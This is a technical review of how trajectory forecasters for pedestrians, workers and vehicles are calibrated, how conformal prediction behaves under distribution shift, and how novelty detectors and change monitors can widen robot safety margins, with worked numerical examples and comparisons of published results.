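As described earlier, the calibration loss pushes the squared Mahalanobis distances towards the chi-squared distribution. In two dimensions, the share of distances up to a value c should be F(c) = 1 − e^(−c/2). The training procedure estimates the actual share F̂ by placing a narrow bell curve on each distance and adding up the curves, which gives a smooth function that gradient descent can work with. It then minimises

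$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|\hat F(c_j)-F(c_j)\big| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert\mu_i-y_i\rvert.$$

The second term keeps the mean forecasts accurate, and β, which is between 1 and 4 depending on the network, balances the two terms. Because the first term pools all pedestrians at a time step, it targets marginal rather than conditional coverage, so a planner would still pass close to anyone whose predicted spread is too small.

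In the planning test, a simulated robot had to cross the area from one side or corner to the opposite one during 16-second excerpts of the recorded crowds. The table shows the share of scenarios with a collision, first with the NLL and then with the calibration loss.

| Scene | Scenarios | Vanilla LSTM | Social-LSTM | Social-STGCNN | DSTIGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 44 | 16% → 9% | 9% → 16% | 5% → 7% | 20% → 9% |
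| HOTEL | 64 | 9% → 11% | 5% → 9% | 20% → 14% | 6% → 9% |
| ZARA | 108 | 18% → 11% | 16% → 12% | 22% → 20% | 15% → 15% |
| UNIV | 52 | 17% → 10% | 15% → 13% | 29% → 15% | 23% → 21% |

Calibration improved in 15 of the 16 pairs, and collisions became less frequent in 10. Across all runs, the collision rate fell from about 16% to 13%.

DSTIGCN on ETH is the most striking case of average error being a poor guide to collision rate. With the calibration loss, its average displacement error nearly tripled, from 1.14 to 3.25 m, but its calibration error fell from 0.157 to 0.060 and its collision rate from 20% to 9%.

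On HOTEL, though, three of the four networks had more collisions despite better calibration. Their calibration improved only slightly (by 0.006 to 0.034), and Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues point out that small improvements in calibration brought no noticeable benefit in planning. The increases could also be due to chance, since each amounts to between one and three collisions.

The favourable result on ETH is also based on few collisions, which fell from nine to four. Even if the new loss prevented five collisions and caused none, five tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way one time in 16. The scenarios aren't independent either. Each excerpt provides four start-goal pairs, so the 44 ETH scenarios probably come from only 11 excerpts, and neighbouring excerpts overlap by half.

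#### How the spread enters the plan

The planner's settings also make it hard to credit calibration with the whole effect. The planner must satisfy two constraints for every pedestrian. The robot has to stay at least 0.8 m from the predicted position, and the Mahalanobis distance d has to satisfy

$$d^2 \ge -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{\det(2\pi\Sigma)}\;\frac{p}{A}\right),$$

where p = 0.2 is the permitted collision probability and A = 0.50 m² is the area of a circle with the combined radius of robot and pedestrian. If the predicted spread is σ in every direction, these settings give a required distance in metres of

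$$\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln(2.5\,\sigma^2)}.$$

For a round region, the probability constraint requires a distance of 0.43 m when the spread is 0.2 m and 0.54 m when it is 0.4 m. The required distance then declines, and above a spread of 0.63 m the constraint requires none, because the forecast is so diffuse that no single spot has a 20% chance of a collision. The required distance therefore never exceeds the fixed minimum of 0.8 m. By the same calculation, the probability constraint can matter only if the region is more than about 2.2 times as long as it is wide.

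The spread must have affected the plans mainly through the planner's cost function, which adds 1,000/d for each pedestrian at each step, where d is the distance to the pedestrian divided by the predicted spread. Passing 1 m from someone adds 400 if the predicted spread is 0.4 m, but only 200 if it is 0.2 m. An overconfident forecast therefore lowers the penalty for the closer path, much as in the two-route example. This experiment doesn't test whether a planner keeps to a stated collision limit.

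Greater caution alone could also explain the improvement. With the calibration loss, the robot using DSTIGCN on ETH took twice as long to reach its goal and travelled 30% further. One could test this by multiplying all the original network's spreads by a constant, chosen to make the robot equally slow. If collisions fell just as much, the benefit would come from wider margins in general rather than better calibration.

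### Too wide near the centre, too narrow at the edge

The average calibration error gives little weight to the outer regions, so the next table shows Social-LSTM's coverage at three levels. For each of three training losses, coverage is averaged over the four scenes. The second loss is an existing method that penalises large Mahalanobis distances directly.

| Training loss | Coverage of 39% region | Coverage of 86% region | Coverage of 99% region | Calibration error |
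|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 54% | 78% | 89% | 0.120 |
| NLL with distance penalty | 74% | 92% | 96% | 0.248 |
| Calibration loss | 48% | 83% | 94% | 0.070 |

With the NLL, the region at one standard deviation is too wide and the region at three is too narrow. If the averages came from one forecaster, an engineer would have to shrink the predicted standard deviation by about 20% to correct the inner region and enlarge it by about 40% to correct the outer region. A planner with a 1% limit depends on the outer region, which pedestrians leave 11% of the time. The calibration loss reduces this to 6%, still about six times the permitted rate.

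The distance penalty has by far the worst calibration error because its inner regions are much too wide. But its outer region misses only 4% of the time, the lowest rate of the three.

### How small a failure probability can a model support?

The problem appears even without distribution shift when the allowed failure probability is very low. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that a self-driving car needs a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ for each ten-second plan. With a failure probability of 0.001, a common choice in research, the car would violate its safety condition about once every three hours. They estimate that human drivers have a failure probability below 10⁻⁷.

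Researchers tested several kinds of uncertainty model on drone recordings of German motorways, under conditions chosen to favour the models. For every test case, the training data included similar traffic and a car that had moved almost identically for the first two seconds. The models received the car's target lane as input, and each prediction had to hold for only two seconds, after which the planner would make a new one.

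| Uncertainty model | Smallest failure probability it supported | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, or a mixture of up to four Gaussians | about 0.01 | Human driving doesn't follow a Gaussian distribution |
| Quantile regression | about 0.1 on motorway data, 0.001 on a million synthetic points | Too few examples outside the region |
| Scenario optimisation (a region enclosing all similar recorded paths) | about 0.0001 with 40,000 paths | Needs far more data and computation |
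| Generative networks that sample possible paths | none established | Over a month of sampling to check 10⁻⁸, and no assurance that the samples match reality |

More data would not solve this soon. For quantile regression, the smallest reliable failure probability fell in proportion to the amount of data, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many recordings. Cheng and colleagues extrapolate that a probability of 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of driving, while all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. They doubt that another method could do much better, because a theoretical lower bound on the data needed to learn such a region follows the same trend.

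More training data can't fix a Gaussian model if what it predicts doesn't follow a Gaussian distribution. In a synthetic test with 10,000 training points, adding uneven noise to a Gaussian made rare violations more than ten times as frequent as the fitted model predicted, and further training data did not improve the fit. Even a perfect correction for distribution shift might therefore not be enough. If the predicted spread adapted exactly to a kneeling worker, the 99.99% region might still be too small even though the 95% region was right.

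The 10⁻⁸ target may be stricter than necessary for the region itself, because a car that leaves its predicted region doesn't necessarily hit anything, and the other driver may brake. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers rarely demand such a low failure rate from a single component, since independent backups can help meet the target. They doubt that this works for predicting people, because several predictors are likely to miss the same unexpected action. They suggest adding rules that people can be relied on to follow, such as not speeding up to hit a car after appearing to let it merge, but such rules don't cover involuntary movements like a worker stumbling.

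### The cost of wide margins

An engineer could make every region larger, but the robot would then have less room to move. At five standard deviations, roughly a 10⁻⁷ chance of failure, the Gaussian tube that Cheng and colleagues fitted around a car extends into the neighbouring lanes. It has to be that wide because drivers occasionally swerve, but then no other car could comfortably drive alongside.

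In the pedestrian tests, the main drawback of the calibration loss was slower journeys. The robot took longer in 13 of the 16 pairs and travelled further in 15. It did not get stuck more often, since the share of runs in which it froze stayed below 2%. Slower journeys can add risk, because a robot that spends longer in a crowd meets more people. This might have contributed to the results on HOTEL, where all four networks produced slower journeys.

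Inaccurate collision calculations can make a robot too cautious even when the spread is right. In a simulation in *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023), a robot that calculated collision probability exactly reached its goal in seven planning sessions. With three approximate methods, every available action appeared to exceed the 1% limit on collision probability, and the robot stopped in front of the obstacle. In another run, the robot reached the goal with one of these methods, but took 15 sessions. Approximations can also underestimate the risk. In a separate example, another of the three methods put the probability of a collision at 0.61%, within the 1% limit, when numerical integration gave 14.82%.

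*Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023) notes that the observed risk of a plan is often far below the permitted risk, because planners treat the collision probabilities at successive steps as independent. This gap can offset some overconfidence. Suppose the arm's planner divides a 5% limit equally among the 15 steps of a half-second forecast, allowing each step a 0.33% chance of failure. If a hand that crosses the margin at one step crosses it at all of them, the risk of the whole plan is also 0.33%. That risk rises to 3.5%, still within the limit, if the true spread is 1.5 times the predicted one, but to 8.7% if it is twice the predicted one. If the crossings happen at different steps, the gap is smaller or absent.

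Widening every margin by the same factor would also add unnecessary clearance where the predicted spread was already right. In the two-route example, doubling both predicted spreads brings the second route back to a 2.5% chance of contact. But the first route would need 1.57 m of clearance instead of 0.78 m, and in a crowded corridor the robot might find no path.

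## Does conformal calibration still protect the margin under shift?

Conformal calibration sets the width of prediction regions from errors on held-out data, so it can correct a spread that is too small even when the cause is unknown. Its guarantee requires no assumptions about the forecaster or the distribution of its errors, but the calibration data must resemble the cases the robot will meet. Several variants relax this requirement, though they either need additional information about the shift or can adjust only after outcomes have fallen outside the predicted regions.

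### The procedure and its guarantee

The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a nominal level of 1 − α:

1. Divide the recordings into a training set and a calibration set of n cases, and train the forecaster on the training set alone.
2. For each calibration case, compute a score Rᵢ that is large when the forecast is poor. The simplest score is the distance between the forecast and the true position, ‖yᵢ − μ(xᵢ)‖.
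3. Sort the scores and let C be the p-th smallest, where p is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If p is larger than n, C is infinite.
4. For a new input x, the region contains every position within distance C of μ(x).

If the score is the distance divided by the predicted spread, C multiplies the spread, so the regions vary in size from input to input.

The proof only needs the rank of the new score. Put the new case's score together with the n calibration scores, and assume that no two are equal. If all n + 1 cases are exchangeable, every order of their scores is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at most C exactly when its rank is p or lower, so

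$$P(R_{\text{new}} \le C) = \frac{p}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 19 calibration cases and a nominal level of 90%, p is 18, and the new error is within C with probability 18/20. High levels need many cases, and at the 99.99% level used by Thumm and colleagues, C is infinite with fewer than 9,999 calibration cases.

The proof uses exchangeability to show that a new forecast error is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. When a worker kneels for the first time, the error will probably rank near the top, and the probability of a miss is then higher than α. Dividing the error by the predicted spread may not help because, as Thumm and colleagues note, errors in unseen situations tend to grow faster than the predicted spread.

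Hossain and colleagues shuffled all the recordings before dividing them, which makes the test data exchangeable with the calibration data. This is impossible in actual use, because the movements to be predicted happen after calibration. Dependence between successive cases can also break exchangeability.

### Regions for a whole path

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) use this procedure in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* to give a robot among pedestrians a safety guarantee for its entire journey. As in the earlier tube example, they divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among the T time steps and calibrate each region at level 1 − δ/T. The planner keeps the robot at least the required clearance plus C away from each predicted position, and replans at every step with new forecasts. If it can always find a path that satisfies this rule,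 the robot keeps the required clearance throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

In a simulation with three pedestrians, δ was 5% and T was 20, so each region had a nominal level of 99.75%. With 2,000 calibration paths, C was the fifth-largest error. All the regions held on 498 of 500 test paths, or 99.6%, well above the required 95%. This surplus could absorb some shift. It arises because the method adds up the miss probabilities as though no path had more than one miss.

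Lindemann and colleagues also simulated a car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians. The car broke the safety constraint in one of 100 runs, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to this test. Each run had 60 steps, but they set the regions for 30 because they had too few calibration paths. This raised the permitted failure probability over a full run from 5% to 10%. For forecasts made at different times, they used the smallest of the calibrated radii, and they let the planner relax the constraint when it found no valid path.

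In both simulations, the calibration and test paths came from the same source, so these results don't show what happens under shift. Later work, including *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, replaces the fixed radius with one that changes during use.

### Calibrating a learned description of movement

A conformal guarantee applies only to the quantity used to compute the scores. In *Uncertainty-aware calibrated 3D human motion forecasting with latent conformal prediction*, Ma, Li and Liang (2026) use an invertible network to map body movements into a latent space, a set of learned numbers whose distribution is easier to forecast. They calibrate the forecast in that space with a copula, a function that describes how the numbers depend on each other. *Uncertainty-aware Probabilistic 3D Human Motion Forecasting* (2025) also uses invertible networks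 to forecast movement in a latent space.

Thumm and colleagues report that the regions of Ma and colleagues contained the actual poses in Human3.6M only 79.3% of the time, against a target of 95%, so they missed about four times as often as permitted. They explain that a guarantee in a latent space does not carry over to the physical space where collisions happen. Ma and colleagues' abstract describes the uncertainty estimates as effective but gives no coverage figure.

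If the network is exactly invertible, though, translating every point of a latent region into a pose preserves the region's coverage. Coverage may be lost when the resulting region, which can be complicated and curved, is replaced by a simpler shape. For example, suppose a latent number z has a standard Gaussian distribution and the position is eᶻ. The 95% interval for z runs from −1.96 to 1.96. Replacing eᶻ with its tangent at z = 0 gives an interval for the position from −0.96 to 2.96, which contains the true position only 86% of the time. It is unclear whether something like this caused the shortfall in Human3.6M. Differences between the calibration and test movements could also have contributed.

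For a safety margin, computing the scores from errors in metres is safer, because the planner has to keep its distance in metres.

### Walking and running

A small example shows what a change in the mix of movements does to a calibrated region. A robot forecasts people's positions. Its errors are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.3 m for people who walk and between 0 and 0.9 m for people who run. Walkers make up 90% of the calibration data. For a radius r of up to 0.3 m, the share of calibration errors inside it is

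$$0.9\cdot\frac{r}{0.3} + 0.1\cdot\frac{r}{0.9} = 3.11\,r,$$

so with plenty of data the 90% radius is 0.29 m. It covers 96% of walkers and 32% of runners. The robot then moves to a building where half the people run, and coverage falls to 64%.

#### Reweighting the calibration data

Weighted conformal prediction restores coverage by counting each calibration case in proportion to how common such cases are in deployment. The weight is the density ratio

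$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{deployment}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}.$$

C is now the smallest radius r for which

$$\sum_{i:\,R_i\le r} w(x_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})\Big].$$

In the example, a walker has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a runner a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The radius rises to 0.72 m, which covers all walkers and 80% of runners, or 90% overall.

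| Calibration | Radius | Walkers covered | Runners covered | Coverage in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, 10% runners | 0.29 m | 96% | 32% | 64% |
| Weighted for 50% runners | 0.72 m | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Weighted for 30% runners by mistake | 0.60 m | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Separate for each group | 0.27 m and 0.81 m | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Unweighted, no runners recorded | 0.27 m | 90% | 30% | 60% |

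The weighting requires knowing the density ratio. In this example, we can get it by counting runners in the new building, without waiting to see how accurate the forecasts are. But the input to a motion forecaster may be a sequence of dozens of coordinates, and the ratio between two distributions of such sequences is hard to estimate, especially for movements that are rare in the calibration data, which get the largest weights. The third row of the table shows the effect of a wrong ratio.

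Large weights also make the result less precise. With 900 walkers and 100 runners in the calibration set, the weighted data are about as informative as 360 equally weighted cases, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw². If only two of the 1,000 calibration cases were runners, each would need a weight of 250. A new runner would have the same weight, so no finite radius could meet the condition above.

If the calibration data contains no running, reweighting can't help. Every calibration error is then at most 0.3 m, so no choice of weights gives a larger finite radius, and 0.3 m covers only 67% of people in the new building. The true density ratio for a runner is infinite, so the valid region is infinite too. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* describes the guarantee of Lindemann and colleagues as limited to familiar data, and adds a safe fallback controller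 for unfamiliar cases.

Reweighting also assumes that forecast errors for a given input have the same distribution as before. If runners in the new building swerve around the robot and the forecast errors for them reach 1.2 m, the weighted radius of 0.72 m covers 80% of people instead of 90%, even with perfect weights.

When the robot can tell walkers from runners, it is better to calibrate each group separately. This needs no density ratio, remains valid whatever the mix of walkers and runners, and gives walkers a much smaller region. SPARC has an optional version of this, which sorts forecasts into bins by their epistemic scale κ and calibrates each bin separately. Each bin still needs enough calibration cases whose errors resemble those the robot meets in use.

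#### Correcting the radius after misses

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, keeps adjusting the regions during use. Their rule changes the nominal level, but a simpler version changes the radius directly. Let eₜ be 1 if the region at time t missed and 0 if it did not. Then

$$C_{t+1} = C_t + \eta\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

where η sets the size of the steps. Adding up all the changes over N forecasts gives

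$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} e_t - \alpha = \frac{C_{N+1}-C_1}{\eta N}.$$

If the errors are bounded, the radius stays bounded too, so the right side shrinks towards zero and the average miss rate approaches α. This holds for any sequence of movements and doesn't require exchangeability.

But the average is a poor guide to when the misses happen. With η = 5 cm and α = 10%, a miss widens the radius by 4.5 cm and a hit narrows it by 0.5 cm. When a person who has been walking starts to run, the radius has to grow from 27 to 81 cm. By the formula, this takes 54/5, or about 11, misses beyond the permitted 10%. When the person walks again, the radius stays larger than any walking error for about 100 forecasts. Those forecasts bring the average back to 90%, but they come too late to protect the person during the run.

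Larger steps reduce the number of extra misses but make the radius fluctuate more. Feedback is also slow, because the robot can't score a half-second forecast until half a second has passed. At 30 forecasts a second, it makes 15 forecasts with the old radius before it learns of the first miss. In the example, runners leave that radius 70% of the time. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses adaptive regions to build a shield that blocks unsafe actions, but such a shield can't adjust to the shift until its regions do.

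#### A test on recorded traffic

*CUQDS* (Huang, He and Miao, 2024) applies online correction to vehicle forecasts. It takes the mean from existing forecasters and adds a Gaussian process to estimate the spread. During use, a rule like the one above adjusts a multiplier for the spread, but it responds to the average of all recorded misses instead of only the latest one. The table shows the coverage for four forecasters on Argoverse, a dataset of traffic in Miami and Pittsburgh, with a target of 90%. SPCI, an alternative method, uses a trained model to predict how wide the interval should be.

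| Forecaster | No calibration | SPCI | Online correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 60% | 71% | 83% |
| LaneGCN | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| LBA | 57% | 60% | 72% |
| LBF | 57% | 61% | 72% |

Online correction gave the best coverage for every forecaster, but coverage never reached 90%. For LaneGCN, Huang and colleagues also tried split conformal prediction, which gave only 40% coverage. If the errors are Gaussian and centred on the forecast, their true spread was about 3.1 times the spread implied by the split conformal intervals, compared with 1.4 times after online correction.

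These figures are not clear evidence about shift, because Huang and colleagues did not construct one. They calibrated on part of Argoverse's official training data and tested on its official validation data, with 39,472 cases in each set. If the two sets were exchangeable, split conformal prediction's coverage would almost certainly have been between 89% and 91%.

One possible cause is that calibration and testing used different formulas for the spread. The uncalibrated interval extends one predicted spread to each side and covered 50%. Split conformal prediction covered less, so its multiplier must have been below 1, provided both results come from the same trained network. The spread therefore seemed too large on the calibration data but was much too small on the test data. The paper gives one formula for the variance in training and another for testing. If calibration used one and testing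 used the other, the mismatch could explain much of the shortfall even if the traffic didn't change.

The online method's shortfall is also surprising. A rule that keeps widening the intervals while misses exceed 10% should bring average coverage close to 90% over tens of thousands of cases, unless its steps are very small. Whatever the cause of the shortfall, the experiment shows that correcting the intervals during use can recover much of the lost coverage, but not how quickly the method would respond to a sudden change.

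#### Preparing for a limited shift

Robust conformal prediction widens the prediction regions in advance, enough to maintain coverage under any shift up to a chosen size. One measure of size is the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A miss, where the outcome falls outside the region, is such an event, so a shift of size ε lowers coverage by at most ε. To keep 90% coverage, an engineer can calibrate at 90% + ε.

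For the walkers and runners, allowing for a shift of 5% increases the radius from 0.29 to 0.45 m. Allowing for 10% increases it to 0.9 m, the largest error possible. The actual change, from 10% to 50% runners, shifts the distribution of errors by 27%. Allowing for that would require a calibration level above 100%, so the method gives no finite radius.

More specific knowledge of the shift allows a smaller radius. If an engineer knows that only the share of runners can change and that it will never exceed half, a radius of 0.72 m is enough for every possible mix. Even if everyone might run, 0.81 m would be enough. But these figures again assume that the recorded data include runners and that the prediction errors for runners stay the same.

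Lindemann and colleagues suggest using a robust method based on f-divergences, a family of measures that includes total variation, but they did not test it. Zhang and Carlone (2025) acknowledge that the video data from which *CUPS* estimates body pose and shape are not fully exchangeable, and they derive two bounds on the resulting loss of coverage. An engineer can use such a bound to see how much lower the true coverage might be, but a planner benefits only if the bound is small or the regions grow to compensate.

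### When the robot's plan causes the shift

A robot can invalidate its own calibration by changing how people move around it. Lindemann and colleagues assume that people move the same way whatever the robot does, which they consider approximately true for a cautious car. But once calibration gives a smaller radius, the planner will pass closer to people, who may step aside in ways that the calibration data don't contain. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because the change in the robot's controller causes it.

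Collecting new data and recalibrating doesn't solve the problem immediately, because the new radius changes the plan again. Suppose that when the planner uses a radius r, people react so that the radius needed for 90% coverage is

$$q(r) = 0.9 - 0.5\,r \quad \text{(in metres)}.$$

The closer the robot comes, the more people deviate from the forecast. The engineer starts with a cautious radius of 1.2 m and finds that 0.3 m would have been enough. But at 0.3 m the robot passes so close to people that it needs 0.75 m. If the engineer keeps resetting the radius to the value last needed, the next radii are 0.75, 0.53 and 0.64 m. They gradually approach 0.6 m, where the radius used equals the radius needed, but every second one is too small. If each metre of change in the radius used changed the radius needed by more than 1 m, the values would swing ever more widely and never settle.

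#### Allowing for people's reactions

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep the region valid after every change of plan, not just at the end. Their robot begins with a radius large enough to be safe. It carries out the same plan many times while people react to it, and the engineer calibrates on the results. Before the plan changes, the method adds an allowance for how far people could deviate in response:

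$$\max_t \lVert y_t(\pi_{\text{new}})-y_t(\pi_{\text{old}})\rVert \le \beta\,\lVert\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert,$$

where π is the robot's sequence of control inputs, y is the person's path and β is a bound on how strongly people react. The new radius has to cover both the errors seen under the old plan and this possible reaction.

In the numerical example, people's deviations change by 0.5 m for each metre of change in the radius. If k is the engineer's bound on this number and q is the radius needed under the old plan, a reduced radius has to satisfy

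$$r_{\text{new}} = q + k\,(r_{\text{old}}-r_{\text{new}}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q+k\,r_{\text{old}}}{1+k}.$$

With the correct bound, k = 0.5, the radius shrinks from 1.2 m to 0.6 m in one step. With an overcautious k = 1, it shrinks to 0.75 m, then 0.64 m, and approaches 0.6 m without ever being too small. But if the engineer assumes k = 0.2, the new radius is 0.45 m, which is too small because 0.68 m is needed once people react.

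Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also account for chance in the calibration data. For a target miss rate α, they choose the radius using the stricter rate

$$\bar\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where n is the number of runs with the current plan and δ is the permitted probability that the calibration set is misleading. With 1,000 runs, a target of 90% and δ = 5%, they would use the 93.9% quantile of the errors.

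*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar bound for several robots and compares the guarantees of other methods for this kind of shift. Reweighting gives marginal coverage for whole paths. Repeated calibration can converge to a stable radius if reactions are weak enough, but it doesn't guarantee coverage after each update. Online adaptation controls only the long-run average coverage.

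#### How strongly do people react?

The guarantee of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues depends on a bound on people's reactions, which can grow quickly with the length of the forecast. Suppose a change of plan directly moves a person by at most 1 cm at each step, and any displacement from earlier steps is multiplied by L. After 20 steps, the bound is 20 cm if L is 1, 57 cm if L is 1.1, and 187 cm if L is 1.2. A small error in L could therefore make the region too large to be useful or too small to be safe.

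The method also assumes that small changes in the robot's movement cause proportionally limited changes in people's movement. This may hold for a pedestrian who drifts aside as a car approaches, but it holds poorly for one deciding whether to cross in front of the car or wait. A slight change in the car's speed can reverse that decision and put the pedestrian several metres from the predicted position.

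## Can a system recognise a novel input in time to widen its margin?

A robot would not need a correct spread for every movement if it could detect the movements its forecaster predicts badly. It could keep the usual margin for ordinary reaches and widen it, or stop, when the worker kneels. This requires a novelty detector, a program that scores each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm has to come before the hand leaves its region, and false alarms have to be rare enough for the robot to get its work done.

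### What the detectors measure

One group of detectors looks for inputs whose features are rare in the training data. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, describe each road user by 128 features h from a forecaster's inner layers and fit a mixture of six Gaussians to the training examples. The novelty score is

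$$-\log q(h) = -\log\sum_{c=1}^{6}\phi_c\,\mathcal{N}(h\mid\mu_c,\Sigma_c),$$

where φ_c is the weight of component c. The score is high where training examples are scarce. Simpler detectors use the Mahalanobis distance to the average training features or the distance to the nearest training examples. Feature collapse defeats all of them, because a novel input with familiar features gets a familiar score.

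Wiederer and colleagues also train a small network to predict the forecast's error from the same features. Its output can be converted to metres, which is closer to what a planner needs. But the network learns only from errors on recorded scenes, so its prediction isn't guaranteed to be right on an unfamiliar one.

A third signal comes from the movement the system has just observed. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) splits the observed path into two halves and trains an extra decoder to predict the second half from the first. The system has already observed the second half, so it can compute the loss immediately. The novelty score is the size of the gradient of this loss with respect to the inputs to the decoder's last layer.

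The loss itself was useless as a score, and the Gaussian formula from earlier suggests why its gradient works better. The gradient with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so an error of 4 cm gives a gradient of 4 per cm if the predicted spread was 1 cm, but only 0.25 per cm if it was 4 cm. The gradient is therefore largest where the decoder was both wrong and confident, whereas the loss also rises in difficult scenes where the decoder correctly predicts a wide spread.

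The next table compares these signals on the Shifts motion data, using the same forecaster for all of them. The AUROC is the probability that a random shifted scene gets a higher score than a random familiar one. A lower retention area means that the score ranks forecast errors better.

| Signal | AUROC | Retention area |
|---|---|---|
| Random score | 50% | 0.536 |
| Forecaster's own predicted distribution | 50.3% | 0.244 |
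| Network that predicts the error | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Density of features | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Gradient of re-forecasting loss | 71.0% | none |
| Perfect score | 100% | 0.190 |

The error-predicting network ranks errors almost perfectly but barely detects a new city or new weather. The density model is better at detecting the shift but much worse at ranking errors. Many drives through Tel Aviv are as easy to forecast as drives through Moscow, so a planner that widened its margin whenever the density model flagged an input as novel would often do so for vehicles that were forecast well.

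De Vita and colleagues also removed right turns, left turns or fast vehicles from Argoverse's training set and tried to detect them in the test set. The gradient score reached 71.3%, 70.3% and 79.2%, ahead of every baseline. However, the removed manoeuvres often had lower gradients than familiar ones, so an alarm set for high gradients would have missed many of them. The result on Shifts was the opposite. They suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so many paths. Another possible cause is that the decoder predicted a large spread for the missing manoeuvres, which would shrink the gradient.

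The gradient score worked far better in a driving simulator, where the task was to distinguish 1,000 safe episodes from 1,000 that ended in a collision, one second before the impact. The AUROC was 99.9% for merging, 96.1% at an intersection and 95.8% at a roundabout. At the intersection, a network that scores inputs by how badly it reconstructs them reached only 64.3%. Computing the gradient score took 3 to 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for this use.

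### How many alarms does a good score miss?

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a robot uses only one, which has to be high enough to keep false alarms rare. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report in *REDOUBT* how their detector performs at a particular threshold. They sorted nuPlan, a dataset of driving scenes, into 73 scenario types and treated the more common half of the types, which make up 95% of the data, as familiar. Their detector estimates the density of a planner's features with flow matching, a method that learns to move points step by step from a simple distribution to that of the training data. Running the steps backwards from a new input gives its density. They combine this density with the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

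The table gives averages over four planners. The last column shows the share of novel scenes that raise no alarm when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar scenes.

| Detector | AUROC | Novel scenes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 73.4% | 79% |
| Density of features (Gaussian mixture) | 74.0% | 80% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 75.7% | 77% |
| REDOUBT | 85.2% | 55% |

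An AUROC of 85% sounds good, yet the detector misses more than half of the novel scenes. A simple model shows that this is normal. Suppose the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow two Gaussians with the same spread, whose means are d spreads apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \text{share missed} = \Phi(1.645-d).$$

An AUROC of 85.2% gives a d of 1.48 and a calculated miss rate of 57% for novel inputs, close to the measured 55%. The gradient score's AUROC of 71% on Shifts would correspond to a miss rate of 81%. A detector would need an AUROC of 99% to miss only 5% of novel inputs while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar ones.

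Suppose again that 2% of reaches at the bench are novel and that the 95% region contains the hand in only 38% of them. A detector as good as REDOUBT catches 45% of the novel reaches. If the robot handles those perfectly and the missed ones are no worse than average, coverage on novel reaches rises from 38% to 66%. The detector also raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary reaches, so about 84% of alarms are false.

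Even a 5% false-alarm rate is hard to accept when the robot makes 30 forecasts a second, since it amounts to 1.5 false alarms every second. If an engineer allowed one an hour, a detector with an AUROC of 99% would miss about 84% of novel inputs under the same Gaussian model. (Real false alarms tend to come in clusters, so a robot would experience fewer separate interruptions than these numbers suggest.)

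Recognising novelty also doesn't help with failures in familiar situations. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a planner trained on left turns through dense traffic still planned a path that hit another vehicle. They therefore added a second network to predict collisions and departures from the drivable area. Its AUROC for collisions was 73% to 76%. Together, the two detectors flagged 90.5% of potentially unsafe scenes. However, "potentially unsafe" includes novel scenes in which nothing went wrong, and a system that raised an alarm every time would score 100%.

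### Waiting for the errors

A monitor can avoid judging the input at all and watch the forecast errors as they arrive. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, build on CUSUM, a standard rule for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. Let f be the density of the errors on familiar data and g their density after a change. The rule computes

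$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b. Ordinary errors pull S back towards zero, while a run of large errors drives it up.

Suppose the hand's forecast error along one axis has a standard deviation of 2 cm on familiar movements and 4 cm on novel ones. Once the movement becomes novel, S grows by an average of 0.81 per forecast. If errors are independent, the average time to a false alarm is at least eᵇ forecasts, so b = 11.6 allows at most about one false alarm an hour at 30 forecasts a second. The alarm then comes roughly 15 forecasts, or half a second, after the first novel error arrives. But that error arrives half a second late, as with adaptive conformal inference, so a hand moving at 2 m/s travels two metres before the alarm.

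Such a monitor can detect a lasting change, like a new worker or a faulty sensor, with very few false alarms, but it is too slow to detect a single stumble in time.

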